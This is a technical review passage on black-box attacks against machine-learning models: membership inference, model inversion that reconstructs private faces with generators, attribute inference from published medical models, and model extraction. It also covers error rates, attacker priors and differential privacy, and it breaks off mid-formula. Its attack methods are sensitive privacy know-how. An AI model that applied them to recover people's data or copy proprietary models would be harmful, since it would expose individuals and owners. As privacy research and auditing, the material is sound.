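# The role of knowledge of the input distribution in black-box attacks and model forensics

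## What an outside attacker may know about a model's training data

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker sends the model inputs and reads its outputs to learn something its owner has kept private, either the training data or the workings of the model. Auditors use similar methods to find out which data a developer used. Most of these methods also rely on what the attacker already knows, or assumes, about the kind of data the model learned from.

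Suppose a face classifier recognises 1,000 people, and two outsiders can send it any image and get back a confidence score for each person. Both want to know what person 412 looks like, but one has a million photographs of other people and the other has none. The outsider without photographs can start from random pixels and keep whatever changes raise the score for person 412, but direct searches of this kind yield unrealistic images, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks. The outsider with photographs can use them to train a generator, a network that produces new faces, and search only among its outputs. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) describes a similar attacker, who trains an inversion network on public photographs of random people. That network could reconstruct the classifier's training images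 of people who were not in those photographs. Because our two outsiders query the same classifier, the difference between their pictures comes from the photographs, so some of the detail in the better picture may be typical of faces in general rather than specific to person 412.

### Access and goals

The target model is the model under attack. An attacker with black-box access can send it inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its weights, the numbers set by training. The outputs may be a score for every label or only the top label. An attacker with white-box access also has the weights, as does anyone who downloads an open model. A white-box attacker can therefore do everything a black-box attacker can, as Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, which puts attacks on training data into one formal framework.

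Attackers pursue four main goals:

- In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether the training set contained it. If it did, the record is a member, and otherwise a non-member.
- In model inversion, the attacker tries to work out what the inputs of some class look like, such as the face behind label 412. The result is a representative of the class, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes it from an actual training record.
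- In model extraction, the attacker uses the target model's answers to build a copy. Exact recovery is out of reach in general, so the usual aim is a different model that performs about as well on the same task.
- In training-set reconstruction, the attacker tries to output the training records themselves. Nobody hands over a candidate to check, which makes this harder than membership inference.

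Attack names vary between papers. In *Inference Attacks*, a survey of more than 200 works, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found papers that use "model inversion" for attribute inference (filling in one unknown field of a person's record) and others that call model inversion "reconstruction". It is safer to identify an attack by its output than by its name.

In model forensics, an investigator makes the same sort of inference, starting from a finished model and trying to establish which data it was trained on, for an audit, a lawsuit or a privacy check. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi et al., 2021) treats membership inference as an auditing tool and notes that both NIST and the British data-protection regulator regard a model's vulnerability to such inference as a possible breach of confidentiality.

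Investigators have access to very different data. A developer's own auditor has the training set and usually a held-out set of records from the same distribution that were left out of training. An author who suspects a company of training on her novels has the novels, but has to look elsewhere for non-members, meaning comparable texts that the company did not train on.

### A ladder of knowledge about the data

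The input distribution is the probability distribution from which the target model's training inputs came. A prior is whatever the attacker assumes about those inputs before looking at the model, and auxiliary data are records the attacker holds in place of the unknown training data. Priors run from almost empty to almost complete:

1. Nothing, apart from the format of the input. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) assumes an attacker of this kind, who has white-box access and so knows the number of input dimensions, but has no samples and no knowledge of the distribution.
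2. The valid input range. Every pixel lies between 0 and 255, say, which still leaves a number of possible 64-by-64 grey images that is nearly 10,000 digits long, almost all of them static.
3. Marginal statistics, meaning the distribution of each feature taken alone, such as the average brightness of every pixel or the share of patients over sixty.
4. Data from a related source. For a face classifier these are strangers' faces from the internet, which an attacker who knows the model's task can easily collect, as *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) observes.
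5. Data from the same distribution, such as other patients of the same hospital in the same years.
6. All training records but one. Salem and colleagues call this attacker "informed", and use the case to measure the worst that could happen to the remaining record.

The middle levels of knowledge are only roughly ordered, since an attacker may have excellent marginal statistics but no examples. Published attacks have tended to assume the higher levels. According to *Breaking the Black-Box* (2024), most earlier inversion attacks assumed that the attacker's images and the training images come from the same distribution, an assumption the paper drops. The standard formal definition of membership inference also gives the attacker access to the data distribution.

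How much data an attacker has matters, as well as how closely that data matches the training distribution. *PrivDFS* (2025), which proposes a defence for models split between a client and several servers, grades attackers by both: those with a limited set from a related distribution, those with a limited set from the same distribution, and those with an unlimited supply from the same distribution.

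*The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) examines how many samples from the data distribution an attacker might need. The "model" it studies is very simple: the average of n data points from a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, published with added noise of size ρ. The attacker sees the noisy average and one point, and has to say whether the point was among the n. In settings where an attacker with full knowledge of the distribution could only just succeed, an attacker who has only samples needs on the order of n + n²ρ² of them. With 1,000 training points and ρ = 0.5, that is about 251,000 samples, ignoring constant factors, or about 250 times the number used to train the model. An attacker who knows the covariance (how the features vary and move together) but not the mean needs only on the order of 1/ρ² samples, which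 is 4 in this example.

An attacker who knows the right fact about the distribution can do without a very large number of examples. Existing attacks use about as many reference records as the training set holds, and Haghifam and colleagues conclude that audits built on these attacks may understate the risk from a better-informed attacker.

An attacker who knows the distribution can turn a membership test into a reconstruction attack. In *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026), the attacker designs the distribution and so knows it exactly. The attacker draws up a list of n²/δ candidate records, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure, and the n training records are drawn at random from that list. The attacker then reconstructs part of the training set by running a membership test on every candidate. For 1,000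 training records and δ = 1%, the list has 100 million entries, and to avoid false hits the test may wrongly flag a non-member only about once in ten billion tries. The attack therefore requires an extremely accurate test, but it also relies heavily on the attacker having the list.

### Error rates, base rates and distribution shift

A membership test gives each record a score, and the tester labels a record a member if its score is above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members the test correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it mislabels as members. If the test identifies 100 of 1,000 members and mislabels 1 of 1,000 non-members at a given threshold, its true-positive rate is 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

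Researchers used to report plain accuracy, which doesn't show whether an attack can identify members with few false positives. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the simplest attack, which guesses "member" when the model's error on a record is low, against an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it caught no members at all. The attack could recognise non-members but couldn't reliably identify members. Some investigators may care more about missing members than about false positives, and *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) gives copyright enforcement as an example.

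Carlini and colleagues favour these two rates partly because neither depends on the share of tested records that are members. That share, the base rate, does affect how far a positive result can be trusted. Papers often call it a "prior" too. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the term in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, where they object to the habit of setting it at one half. The base rate has nothing to do with the ladder above, since an attacker can know the distribution of faces perfectly without knowing whether one candidate in two or one in a thousand is a member.

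With base rate p, the precision of the test, meaning the share of its accusations that are correct, is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Take the test above and 10,000 records. If 1,000 are members, it flags 100 of them and 9 non-members, and 92% of its accusations are right. If only 100 are members, it flags 10 of them and about 10 non-members, and an accusation is worth a coin flip. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, ask for a precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10% before they count an attack as reliable, and this test would narrowly fail.

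All of that assumes the tester set the threshold correctly, which distribution shift can prevent. Distribution shift is a difference between two data distributions, usually between the auxiliary data and the training data, or between members and non-members. Suppose the scores of the tester's auxiliary non-members follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a threshold of 3.09, the test wrongly flags 0.1% of them as members. If the real non-members come from a slightly different source and score half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold flags 0.48% of them, and the tester can't detect this from their own data. Among the 10,000 records with 1,000 members, that means 43 false accusations where the tester expected 9. If the test still catches 100 members, its precision falls from 92% to 70%.

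*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) re-tests a leading attack that relies on shadow models, which the attacker trains on auxiliary data to imitate the target model. The tests set thresholds using only the shadow models, as an outsider must, and used base rates of 10% or less. Precision often dropped from nearly perfect to much lower, even though the attacker had data from the right distribution. Earlier work cited in the paper found that even a mild mismatch between shadow and target models can raise the false-positive rate.

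### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a single record, however much the attacker knows beforehand. It is a property of the training algorithm: adding or removing one record may change the distribution of the algorithm's output only by a bounded amount. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the usual form. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs of the algorithm A,

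P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The δ here is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

A survey technique from 1965 illustrates what ε measures. Each respondent to a sensitive yes-or-no question flips a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. A person whose true answer is yes therefore says yes 75% of the time, and a person whose true answer is no says yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = log 3, or about 1.1.

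In a differentially private model, ε limits how much the model's outputs can raise an attacker's confidence that a record was in the training data. When δ is zero, the odds of membership can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, according to a bound in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). If ε = log 3, an attacker who starts from a base rate of 10% can go from odds of 1:9 to at most 3:9, a probability of 25%, while an attacker of the same model who starts from 50% can reach at most 75%.

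Some large models have been trained with privacy budgets in this range. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a billion parameters at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts from a 10% base rate of membership in the training data can raise that probability to at most 45%. When the researchers prompted the model with the openings of about a million training excerpts, they detected no memorised continuations. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) at a time and counts repeated sequences separately, so a text that occurs several times in the training data has weaker protection. Private training also reduced performance, leaving the model about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

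### What the prior achieves alone

The test to put to any of these attacks is how well someone could have done with the prior alone, without the model. Salem and colleagues make this the baseline G for measuring success, and define the attacker's advantage as

advantage = (success rate − G) / (1 − G).

If 90% of the people in a medical dataset are non-smokers, an attacker who always answers "non-smoker" is right 90% of the time. An attack on the model that is right 92% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2, because it eliminates a fifth of that attacker's errors. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which an attacker who already knows the answer is right every time but learns nothing from the model.

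An attacker who knows the input distribution can sometimes infer membership without querying the model. Salem and colleagues describe a membership experiment that takes its non-members only from records outside the training set. Suppose one record accounts for half of the distribution and a thousand others share the rest. Any training set of reasonable size will contain the common record, so a randomly chosen member is that record about half the time, and a non-member never is. On an even mix of members and non-members, an attacker who guesses "member" for the common record and "non-member" for any other is right about 75% of the time. A guess made from the record alone is called a blind baseline.

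For the face classifier, the baseline is how often a face from the same generator, produced without querying the classifier, would pass for person 412. For an extracted copy, it is the model the attacker could have trained without the target's answers. These baselines are harder to determine than the odds of a coin flip, because it may be impossible to model exactly what a real attacker knows. Salem and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem where possible by asking the attacker to choose between two values that are equally likely beforehand, so that an attacker relying only on the prior would be right 50% of the time.

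## Model inversion: reconstructing faces with a generator trained on other faces

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "model inversion" in a study of a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, depending on age, weight, other medicines and two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers often publish such models while keeping the patient records private. The attacker in the study can query the model, knows a patient's dose and a few facts such as age and race, and wants to find out which variant of a gene the patient carries.

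### Guessing a gene from a dose

The attacker lists every combination of attributes x that agrees with what they know about the patient, and runs each one through the model. For each possible variant v of the gene, they then compute

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d),

where the sum runs over the combinations in which the gene has variant v. Here y is the patient's real dose and f(x) is the dose the model predicts. The term π(y, f(x)) is the probability that a patient really needs y when the model predicts f(x), and the attacker can estimate it from the model's published error. The remaining terms are the marginal probabilities of the attribute values, which medical studies commonly publish too. The attacker picks the variant with the highest score.

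Suppose the attacker knows everything except the patient's VKORC1 variant. In the patient's population, 30% of patients have variant A/A, 34% have A/G and 36% have G/G. The patient takes a low dose, and π, which measures how well that dose fits the model's prediction for each variant, is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying each share by its π gives scores of 0.27, 0.136 and 0.036, so the attacker picks A/A, which has 61% of the total. Now suppose the patient belongs to a population in which the shares are 5%, 35% and 60%. The scores become 0.045, 0.14 and 0.06, and the attacker should pick A/G. The model and the dose are the same in both cases, so an attacker who uses the marginals of the wrong population can infer the wrong variant.

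Multiplying the marginals also treats the attributes as independent. Fredrikson and colleagues defend this as the least biased choice for someone who knows only the marginals, but concede that the attack may do badly when the attributes depend on each other.

On real data, the attack predicted patients' VKORC1 variant with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For CYP2C9, it did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time. The attack was only about 3 percentage points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training set than for patients outside it. Most of the 22-point gain therefore came from the general relation between VKORC1 and warfarin dose, which also holds for patients outside the training set.

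### The imputation objection

Statisticians have used imputation since the 1970s to predict missing fields from known ones. An attacker who knows someone's age, race and weight can predict other attributes the same way, without attacking a model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether attribute inference achieves anything more. Fredrikson and colleagues had used a baseline of always guessing the most common variant. This was a weaker baseline than imputation would have been, because it ignored everything the attacker knew about the individual patient.

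Jayaraman and Evans trained classifiers on two datasets, 50,000 records from Texas hospitals and 50,000 from the US census, and tested four black-box attacks, including one that earlier work had found better than the 2014 method. Always guessing the most common ethnicity for hospital patients was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. Three of the attacks were right between 58% and 64% of the time. The fourth reached 74%, but it multiplied the model's confidence by the imputed probability, and its accuracy was close to that of imputation in every test.

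They then set a harder task, naming the 100 patients out of 10,000 who are most likely to be Hispanic. Picking at random would be right 28% of the time. The table shows the share of correct picks by the number of records the attacker held from the training distribution. Both attacks in the table also use imputation.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
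| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 records, access to the model made almost no difference. With 50, imputation did worse than chance, while the white-box attack, which uses the ten neurons most strongly related to the sensitive value, was still right half the time. Access to the model also helped when the sample was skewed. When the attacker had 500 census records from thinly populated areas and looked for Asian respondents, imputation was right 46% of the time and the white-box attack 85%.

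So the model was most useful to attackers with poor data, and it mainly gave them knowledge of the distribution. Jayaraman and Evans found that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training set. They still regard this as a privacy problem wherever the distribution isn't public, since the model lets an attacker make better guesses about individuals. But a correct guess doesn't show that the model memorised anybody's record.

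### From pixels to a generator

When the target is a face classifier, the unknown attributes are the pixels of the face image. They have too many possible combinations to list, and multiplying the marginals of individual pixels would give a distribution that fits random noise better than faces. The obvious alternative is to search over pixel values directly, using the classifier's score as a guide.

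Zhang, Jia and colleagues (*The Secret Revealer*, 2019) ran an earlier attack of this kind on three deep face classifiers. The classifiers assigned the resulting images to the right people, but the images were meaningless patterns, and a separate classifier recognised essentially none of them. A face classifier is trained to tell people apart in photographs of faces, and nothing in that training stops it from assigning static to a person with high confidence. A vast number of meaningless images therefore score well, and a search through pixels ends at one of them.

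Zhang and colleagues limited the search with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator D is trained to distinguish these images from real photographs. After training on faces, the generator turns most latent vectors into something like a face. The attacker can then adjust the latent vector instead of the pixels.

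Their attack is white-box and has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains the GAN on public photographs of people who aren't in the private training set. An extra term in the training objective rewards the generator for producing faces that look different from one another to the target model, because the model can't guide a search among faces it sees as identical. In the second stage, the attacker looks for the latent vector z that minimises

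−D(G(z)) − 100 × log C(G(z)),

where C(G(z)) is the target model's probability that the image shows the target person. The first term penalises unrealistic images, and the second penalises images that the model doesn't assign to that person. The attacker runs the search from five random starting points, for 1,500 steps each, and keeps the result with the best score from the target model. These are the two ingredients of the warfarin rule, fit to the model and prior probability, with a trained generator and discriminator in place of the table of marginals.

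For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained the target models on 30,000 pictures of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The attacker had pictures of the other people in the collection. A separate classifier, 96% accurate on the 1,000 people, recognised the right person in 28%, 44% and 46% of the reconstructions from the three target models. To measure what the prior achieves alone, they also generated faces from the attacker's pictures without using the target model. The classifier recognised none of these, so the identity in the successful reconstructions came from the target model.

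The result is less clear-cut when the attacker starts with part of the picture. Given a photograph with the centre of the face blanked out, the generator alone filled the gap well enough for the judge to recognise the person 34% of the time, and the full attack raised this to between 78% and 82%. That is an advantage of about 0.7 by the measure Salem and colleagues proposed, which discounts the prior's success. The prior matters even more for general attributes. With no picture to start from, the generator alone matched the target on whether they wore glasses 78% of the time, and the attack did so 90% of the time.

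Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, extracted more information from the target model by using it while training the GAN. They had it label every public photograph with its probabilities for each private person (a stranger's photograph might be labelled 20% person 412), and trained the discriminator to predict those labels as well as to spot fakes. This pushes the generator to keep the facial features that the target model uses to tell people apart. In the second stage, they searched for a region of latent vectors, described by a mean and a spread, that yields many pictures of the target person. Against one of the three CelebA models, accuracy rose from 21% for the older attack to 72%. Searching for a region without using the labels reached 47%, and using the labels without searching for a region reached 35%.

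### Public images from the wrong source

In the tests so far, the attacker's photographs came from the same collection as the training data and differed only in who was in them. Zhang and colleagues varied both the amount and the source of the public data. Cutting the number of people in the public set from 1,000 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points, for example from 78% to 72%. These accuracies are far above the 28% to 46% that the attack achieved from scratch and close to its results on partly blanked-out photographs, so the attacker in this test seems to have had part of each picture too. An attacker with nothing to start from might lose more accuracy with a small public set.

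Changing the source reduced accuracy more. With PubFig83, a set of 13,600 photographs of 83 public figures, who wear sunglasses in many of them, accuracy fell from 77–81% to 48–56%. Much of the loss was due to framing. After Zhang and colleagues rotated the pictures to level the eyes and cropped out the background, accuracy recovered to 66–70%.

Chen and colleagues, whose attacker started from scratch, saw larger drops. Their result fell from 72% to 36% when they trained the generator on FFHQ, a varied set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr, and to 13% when they trained it on FaceScrub, another celebrity collection. They suggest that FaceScrub's low resolution, poor lighting and partly hidden faces may be the cause. The same attack later reached 39% with a cleaned version of FaceScrub, which fits that explanation.

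An experiment with handwritten digits shows how an attack can fail without the attacker noticing. Chen and colleagues trained a target model on the digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only the digits 5 to 9. When the Secret Revealer attack tried to reconstruct a 0, it tended to produce a 6. The target model had not been trained on any 6s and gave the image a high score as a 0. The mistake showed up only under a classifier that covered all ten digits, which accepted just 8% of the attack's output. The knowledge-enriched attack reached 68% and produced recognisable zeros, although its public data contained none. Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported 80% for the Secret Revealer on the reverse task, attacking a model of 5 to 9 with the digits 0 to 4, after enlarging the public set with blends of its own images. How much a mismatch between the public and private data weakens an attack seems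 to depend a good deal on whether the public data contain images that the target model mistakes for the target class.

### Attacks designed for a mismatch

Both of these attacks train their own generator. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) instead used publicly available StyleGAN2 generators, so they didn't choose the training images. They left the discriminator out of the search because it pulls every image towards the style of the public data. They also cropped and resized each generated face to resemble the target model's training images, with some random variation at every step so that the search couldn't settle on an image that scores well only at one exact size and position.

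Struppek and colleagues' other main change was to the loss function, the quantity that the search minimises. The usual loss function gives the search little guidance as the model's score approaches 1, so the face can keep chance features from the random starting point. They replaced it with one that still guides the search at high scores. Against one FaceScrub model, the full attack reached 94%, and switching back to the usual loss function cut this to 76%.

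Two older attacks did much worse with generators trained on FFHQ. Against a different FaceScrub model, the Secret Revealer reached 13% and the knowledge-enriched attack 6%, compared with 88% for Plug & Play. The knowledge-enriched attack had been the stronger of the two older attacks when the data matched. Struppek and colleagues suspect that shaping the generator around the target model encourages misleading images when the public data differ from the target's training data.

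They also tried a generator trained on MetFaces, a set of faces from works of art. Attack accuracy fell from 93–95% to 73–80% against three FaceScrub models, and from 73–83% to 31–40% against three CelebA models. The attack worked for some people and failed for others, which they attributed to a lack of variety in the painted and sculpted faces.

All these attacks need the target model's weights, but *Breaking the Black-Box* describes one that needs only its scores. The attacker repeatedly generates a batch of faces, scores them with the target model, and moves the search towards the latent vectors whose faces scored best. Each latent vector consists of the 512 numbers that enter StyleGAN2, which the generator's first few layers convert into a description of the face's style. Those layers are essential for keeping the search among plausible faces. When the attacker adjusted the style description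 directly, accuracy against a CelebA model dropped from 78% to 0.03%.

In these tests, a generator trained on realistic photographs of strangers helped the attacker much more than the target model's weights did. With an FFHQ generator, Plug & Play reached 88% accuracy against this CelebA model using the weights, and the black-box attack reached 78% without them. The black-box attack's accuracy fell to 24% when it had to use the generator trained on artworks. Accuracy therefore dropped by about 10 percentage points without the weights, and by a further 53 without the realistic photographs. For a FaceScrub model, the drops were 7 and 32 points.

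Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. The attacker first has the target model pick out, for each private person, the public photographs that it finds most similar. The diffusion model then learns to draw each of these groups separately. The idea of grouping comes from a 2023 attack called PLG-MI, which uses it to train a GAN. Li and colleagues ran four attacks against the same CelebA model with public images from three sources, and a separate classifier judged how many reconstructions showed the right person:

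| Attack | CelebA, other people | FFHQ | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Revealer (2019) | 23% | 8% | 11% |
| Knowledge-enriched (2020) | 63% | 34% | 39% |
| PLG-MI (2023) | 97% | 87% | 83% |
| Diffusion-based (2024) | 93% | 78% | 75% |

Every attack loses accuracy when the source changes, but the two newer ones lose a much smaller share. The diffusion-based attack lost less than 3 points against a second CelebA model when it used FFHQ. Li and colleagues' attack is slightly less accurate than PLG-MI, but its pictures resemble the private photographs more closely on most measures, and people in their user study preferred the more faithful images.

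Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In Li and colleagues' tests with 64-by-64 images, Plug & Play reached only about 20%. When they raised the image size to 224 by 224, closer to what Plug & Play's designers had intended, it reached 77% against the second model.

### What the reconstructed face represents

Any convincing face that the model assigns to person 412 counts as a success in these searches, even if it matches no particular photograph. The knowledge-enriched attack produces many such faces for each person, with different poses, expressions and beards.

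Li and colleagues followed the latent vectors during a PLG-MI attack. As the vectors drifted away from the values on which the generator had trained, the pictures looked worse. The search had gone past a typical face towards whatever the classifier responds to most strongly, so the output isn't quite an average of the training photographs either.

Much of the detail must come from the generator. Struppek and colleagues point out that a classifier only has to learn a combination of features that no other person in its training set shares. If only one person in the set has both a beard and thick glasses, the classifier may encode little about the shape of that person's nose, and the generator will supply one. In their experiments, the FFHQ generator added backgrounds to faces whose training pictures had none. A viewer cannot tell from the reconstructed image which parts the classifier determined.

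Differential privacy doesn't necessarily prevent the attack, because the attack recovers what the images in a class have in common. Zhang and colleagues attacked digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, and even at a very strict setting, ε = 0.1, the attack worked better with the target model than with the generator alone. Differential privacy hides whether any single image was in the training set, but not the shape of an 8, which thousands of images share. Fredrikson and colleagues blocked most of their own attack at ε = 1 or below, but in simulated trials, patients given doses by such private models had a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. Zhang and colleagues argue that some exposure is unavoidable, because the better a model predicts a label from sensitive features, the more its answers reveal about those features to an attacker with a good prior.

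Researchers have several ways to check whether a reconstruction shows the target person. Zhang and colleagues ran the generator without the target model. Chen and colleagues looked up the public photograph closest to each target person and found that the attack had produced a new face instead of copying a lookalike. Others use a separate face-recognition network to measure how far a reconstruction is from the nearest private photograph. By one such measure, Plug & Play images made with a generator trained on FFHQ were about 0.7 from the nearest FaceScrub photograph, compared with a baseline of 0.63 for the dataset itself. With the generator trained on artworks, the distance was between 0.94 and 0.98.

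Most of the accuracy figures, though, depend on a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the model under attack. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) casts doubt on that method. In one experiment, the usual classifier accepted 91% of the reconstructions, while a multimodal AI model that compared them with the private photographs accepted 28%. By this stricter standard, about 70% of the reconstructions the classifier accepted were false successes, showing faces without the target's identifying features. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures may well make the same mistakes, in which case an image that fools one will often fool the other. Published accuracies above 90% are best read as a measure of how often classifiers accept an attack's reconstructions.

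In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first systematic study of inversion on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They fine-tuned four open models to answer "Who is the person in the image?" with a name. The white-box attacker then searched the outputs of a generator trained on FFHQ for a face that makes the model produce the target's name. A name consists of several tokens, and some depend on the image more than others. Once a model has produced a first name, for example, it may be able to predict the surname from the text alone. The attack therefore gives more weight to the tokens for which the model's attention to the image is strongest.

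Human judges comparing the reconstructions with the private photographs accepted 61% of them, and a multimodal AI judge accepted almost the same share for one of the models. This is lower than the best scores against ordinary classifiers, but the judges were harder to fool. The attack also shows that a model can reveal faces through text alone. In many vision-language models, the image encoder doesn't change during training, so the private information must come from the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder.

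An attacker outside the laboratory has neither the private photographs nor a separate classifier trained on them to check the reconstructed faces. Struppek and colleagues show three quite different faces that a target model assigned to the same person with scores close to 1, though none resembled that person. To filter out such failures, they randomly crop and stretch each finished face 100 times and keep the faces whose scores remain highest. The scores of the three false faces fell almost to zero under this test. Leaving out this selection reduced the attack's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so it removes many of the failures. It can't remove a mistake that the target model makes consistently. For example, a model trained only on the digits 0 to 4 might still classify a 6 as a 0 however the attacker crops it.

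## Model extraction: copying a classifier with images from the wrong source

A classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 4 may label a 6 as a 0. That label misleads an attacker who wants to see the training images, but it can help one who wants to copy the classifier, because it shows which other shapes the classifier treats as a 0. The attacker trains the copy on the classifier's answers, so they only have to find inputs to send. How closely those inputs must resemble the training data depends on the task and on what the attacker wants from the copy.

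### Three kinds of copy

A company that wants to sell a rival service needs a copy that does the task well. An attacker who plans to fool the target model needs one that repeats its answers, including the wrong ones, because they will design misleading inputs on the copy and hope that these work on the target too. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, give the usual measure for each aim. Let f be the target model, g the copy, and x₁ to x_N a set of test inputs with true labels y₁ to y_N. Then

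accuracy = (number of test inputs with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N,

fidelity = (number of test inputs with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N.

A copy's accuracy can differ from its fidelity. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied an image classifier that was 93.6% accurate, using 45,000 images from the same source as its training data. Their copy was 96.7% accurate. It had an advantage because its initial weights came from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Its fidelity was 93.5%. The copy gave the same answer as the target on 98% of the images the target got right, but on only 21% of those the target got wrong.

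Some attackers want g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes this aim as recovering the original weights, except for changes that can't affect the output, such as reordering the neurons in a layer.

Accuracy and fidelity both depend on the input distribution, because they are averages over test inputs that normally come from it. If only one test image in a thousand shows a cat, a copy can get every cat wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points. An attacker who doesn't know the distribution therefore doesn't know which inputs the copy has to get right. If the copy must instead match the target on every possible input, an image of static counts as much as a photograph, and the definition of success no longer depends on the distribution.

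### Querying with the wrong pictures

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tested how much the choice of pictures matters. One of their two target models sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The other reads the digits in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They queried each target with up to 50,000 different pictures from one source at a time and trained copies on the probabilities the target returned. The table gives each copy's accuracy on the target's own test images.

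| Pictures used as queries | Copy of the CIFAR-10 model (target: 95.5%) | Copy of the SVHN model (target: 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.5% | – |
| SVHN house numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits only | – | 96.1% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The copy of the CIFAR-10 model depended heavily on the source of the pictures. A copy made with CIFAR-100 was nearly as good as the target. CIFAR-100 has a hundred different classes, but both sets come from the same larger collection of small web images. With pictures of house numbers, the copy's accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. The MNIST digits did worse still. They are smaller and have no colour, so Truong and colleagues had to enlarge them and repeat their values in all three colour channels. A copy made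 with random noise was no better than guessing among ten classes.

The house-number model was far easier to copy. Photographs of cats and ships worked about as well as house numbers as queries, and even noise produced a copy that classified 84% of the digits correctly. When the queries showed only five of the ten digits, the copy still learned to recognize the other five. It must have learned them from the probabilities the target assigned to those digits on pictures of the five it was shown.

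Truong and colleagues hypothesize that reading digits is a simpler task, which a network can learn even from the target's answers to noise, and that similar pictures matter mainly when the task is complex. Two target models are too few to settle the question.

*Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) provides a third case. The target model sorts photographs of celebrities into eight groups by whether the person is male, is smiling and has their mouth slightly open. The target's accuracy is 76.9%, and a copy trained on noise reached 70.6%. With the same 20 million queries, the same noise attack reached only 32.8% against a CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of 93%. Photographs of faces are hardly simpler than the photographs of ships in CIFAR-10, so the attack's success seems to depend on how simple the decision is rather than how simple the images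 are.

The sources in the table differ from one another in many ways at once. To change the distance from the training data gradually, Truong and colleagues blended pictures:

x = (1 − λ) × (CIFAR-10 photograph) + λ × (picture from the other source).

At λ = 0 the query is a CIFAR-10 photograph, at λ = 1 it is a house number or a handwritten digit, and in between it is a blend of the two. The copy's accuracy fell as λ rose, with either source. This supports the view that distance from the training data causes the loss, but the experiment tested only one way of moving away from that data, using blended images that no outsider would happen to have. Truong and colleagues conclude that for a complex task, finding a good substitute set could cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

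### Similar pictures or varied answers

Liu and colleagues doubt that resemblance explains everything. They queried a CIFAR-10 model with pictures from several sources and measured how evenly its answers were spread over the ten classes. If αₖ is the average probability that the target assigns to class k over all the queries, the measure is the entropy

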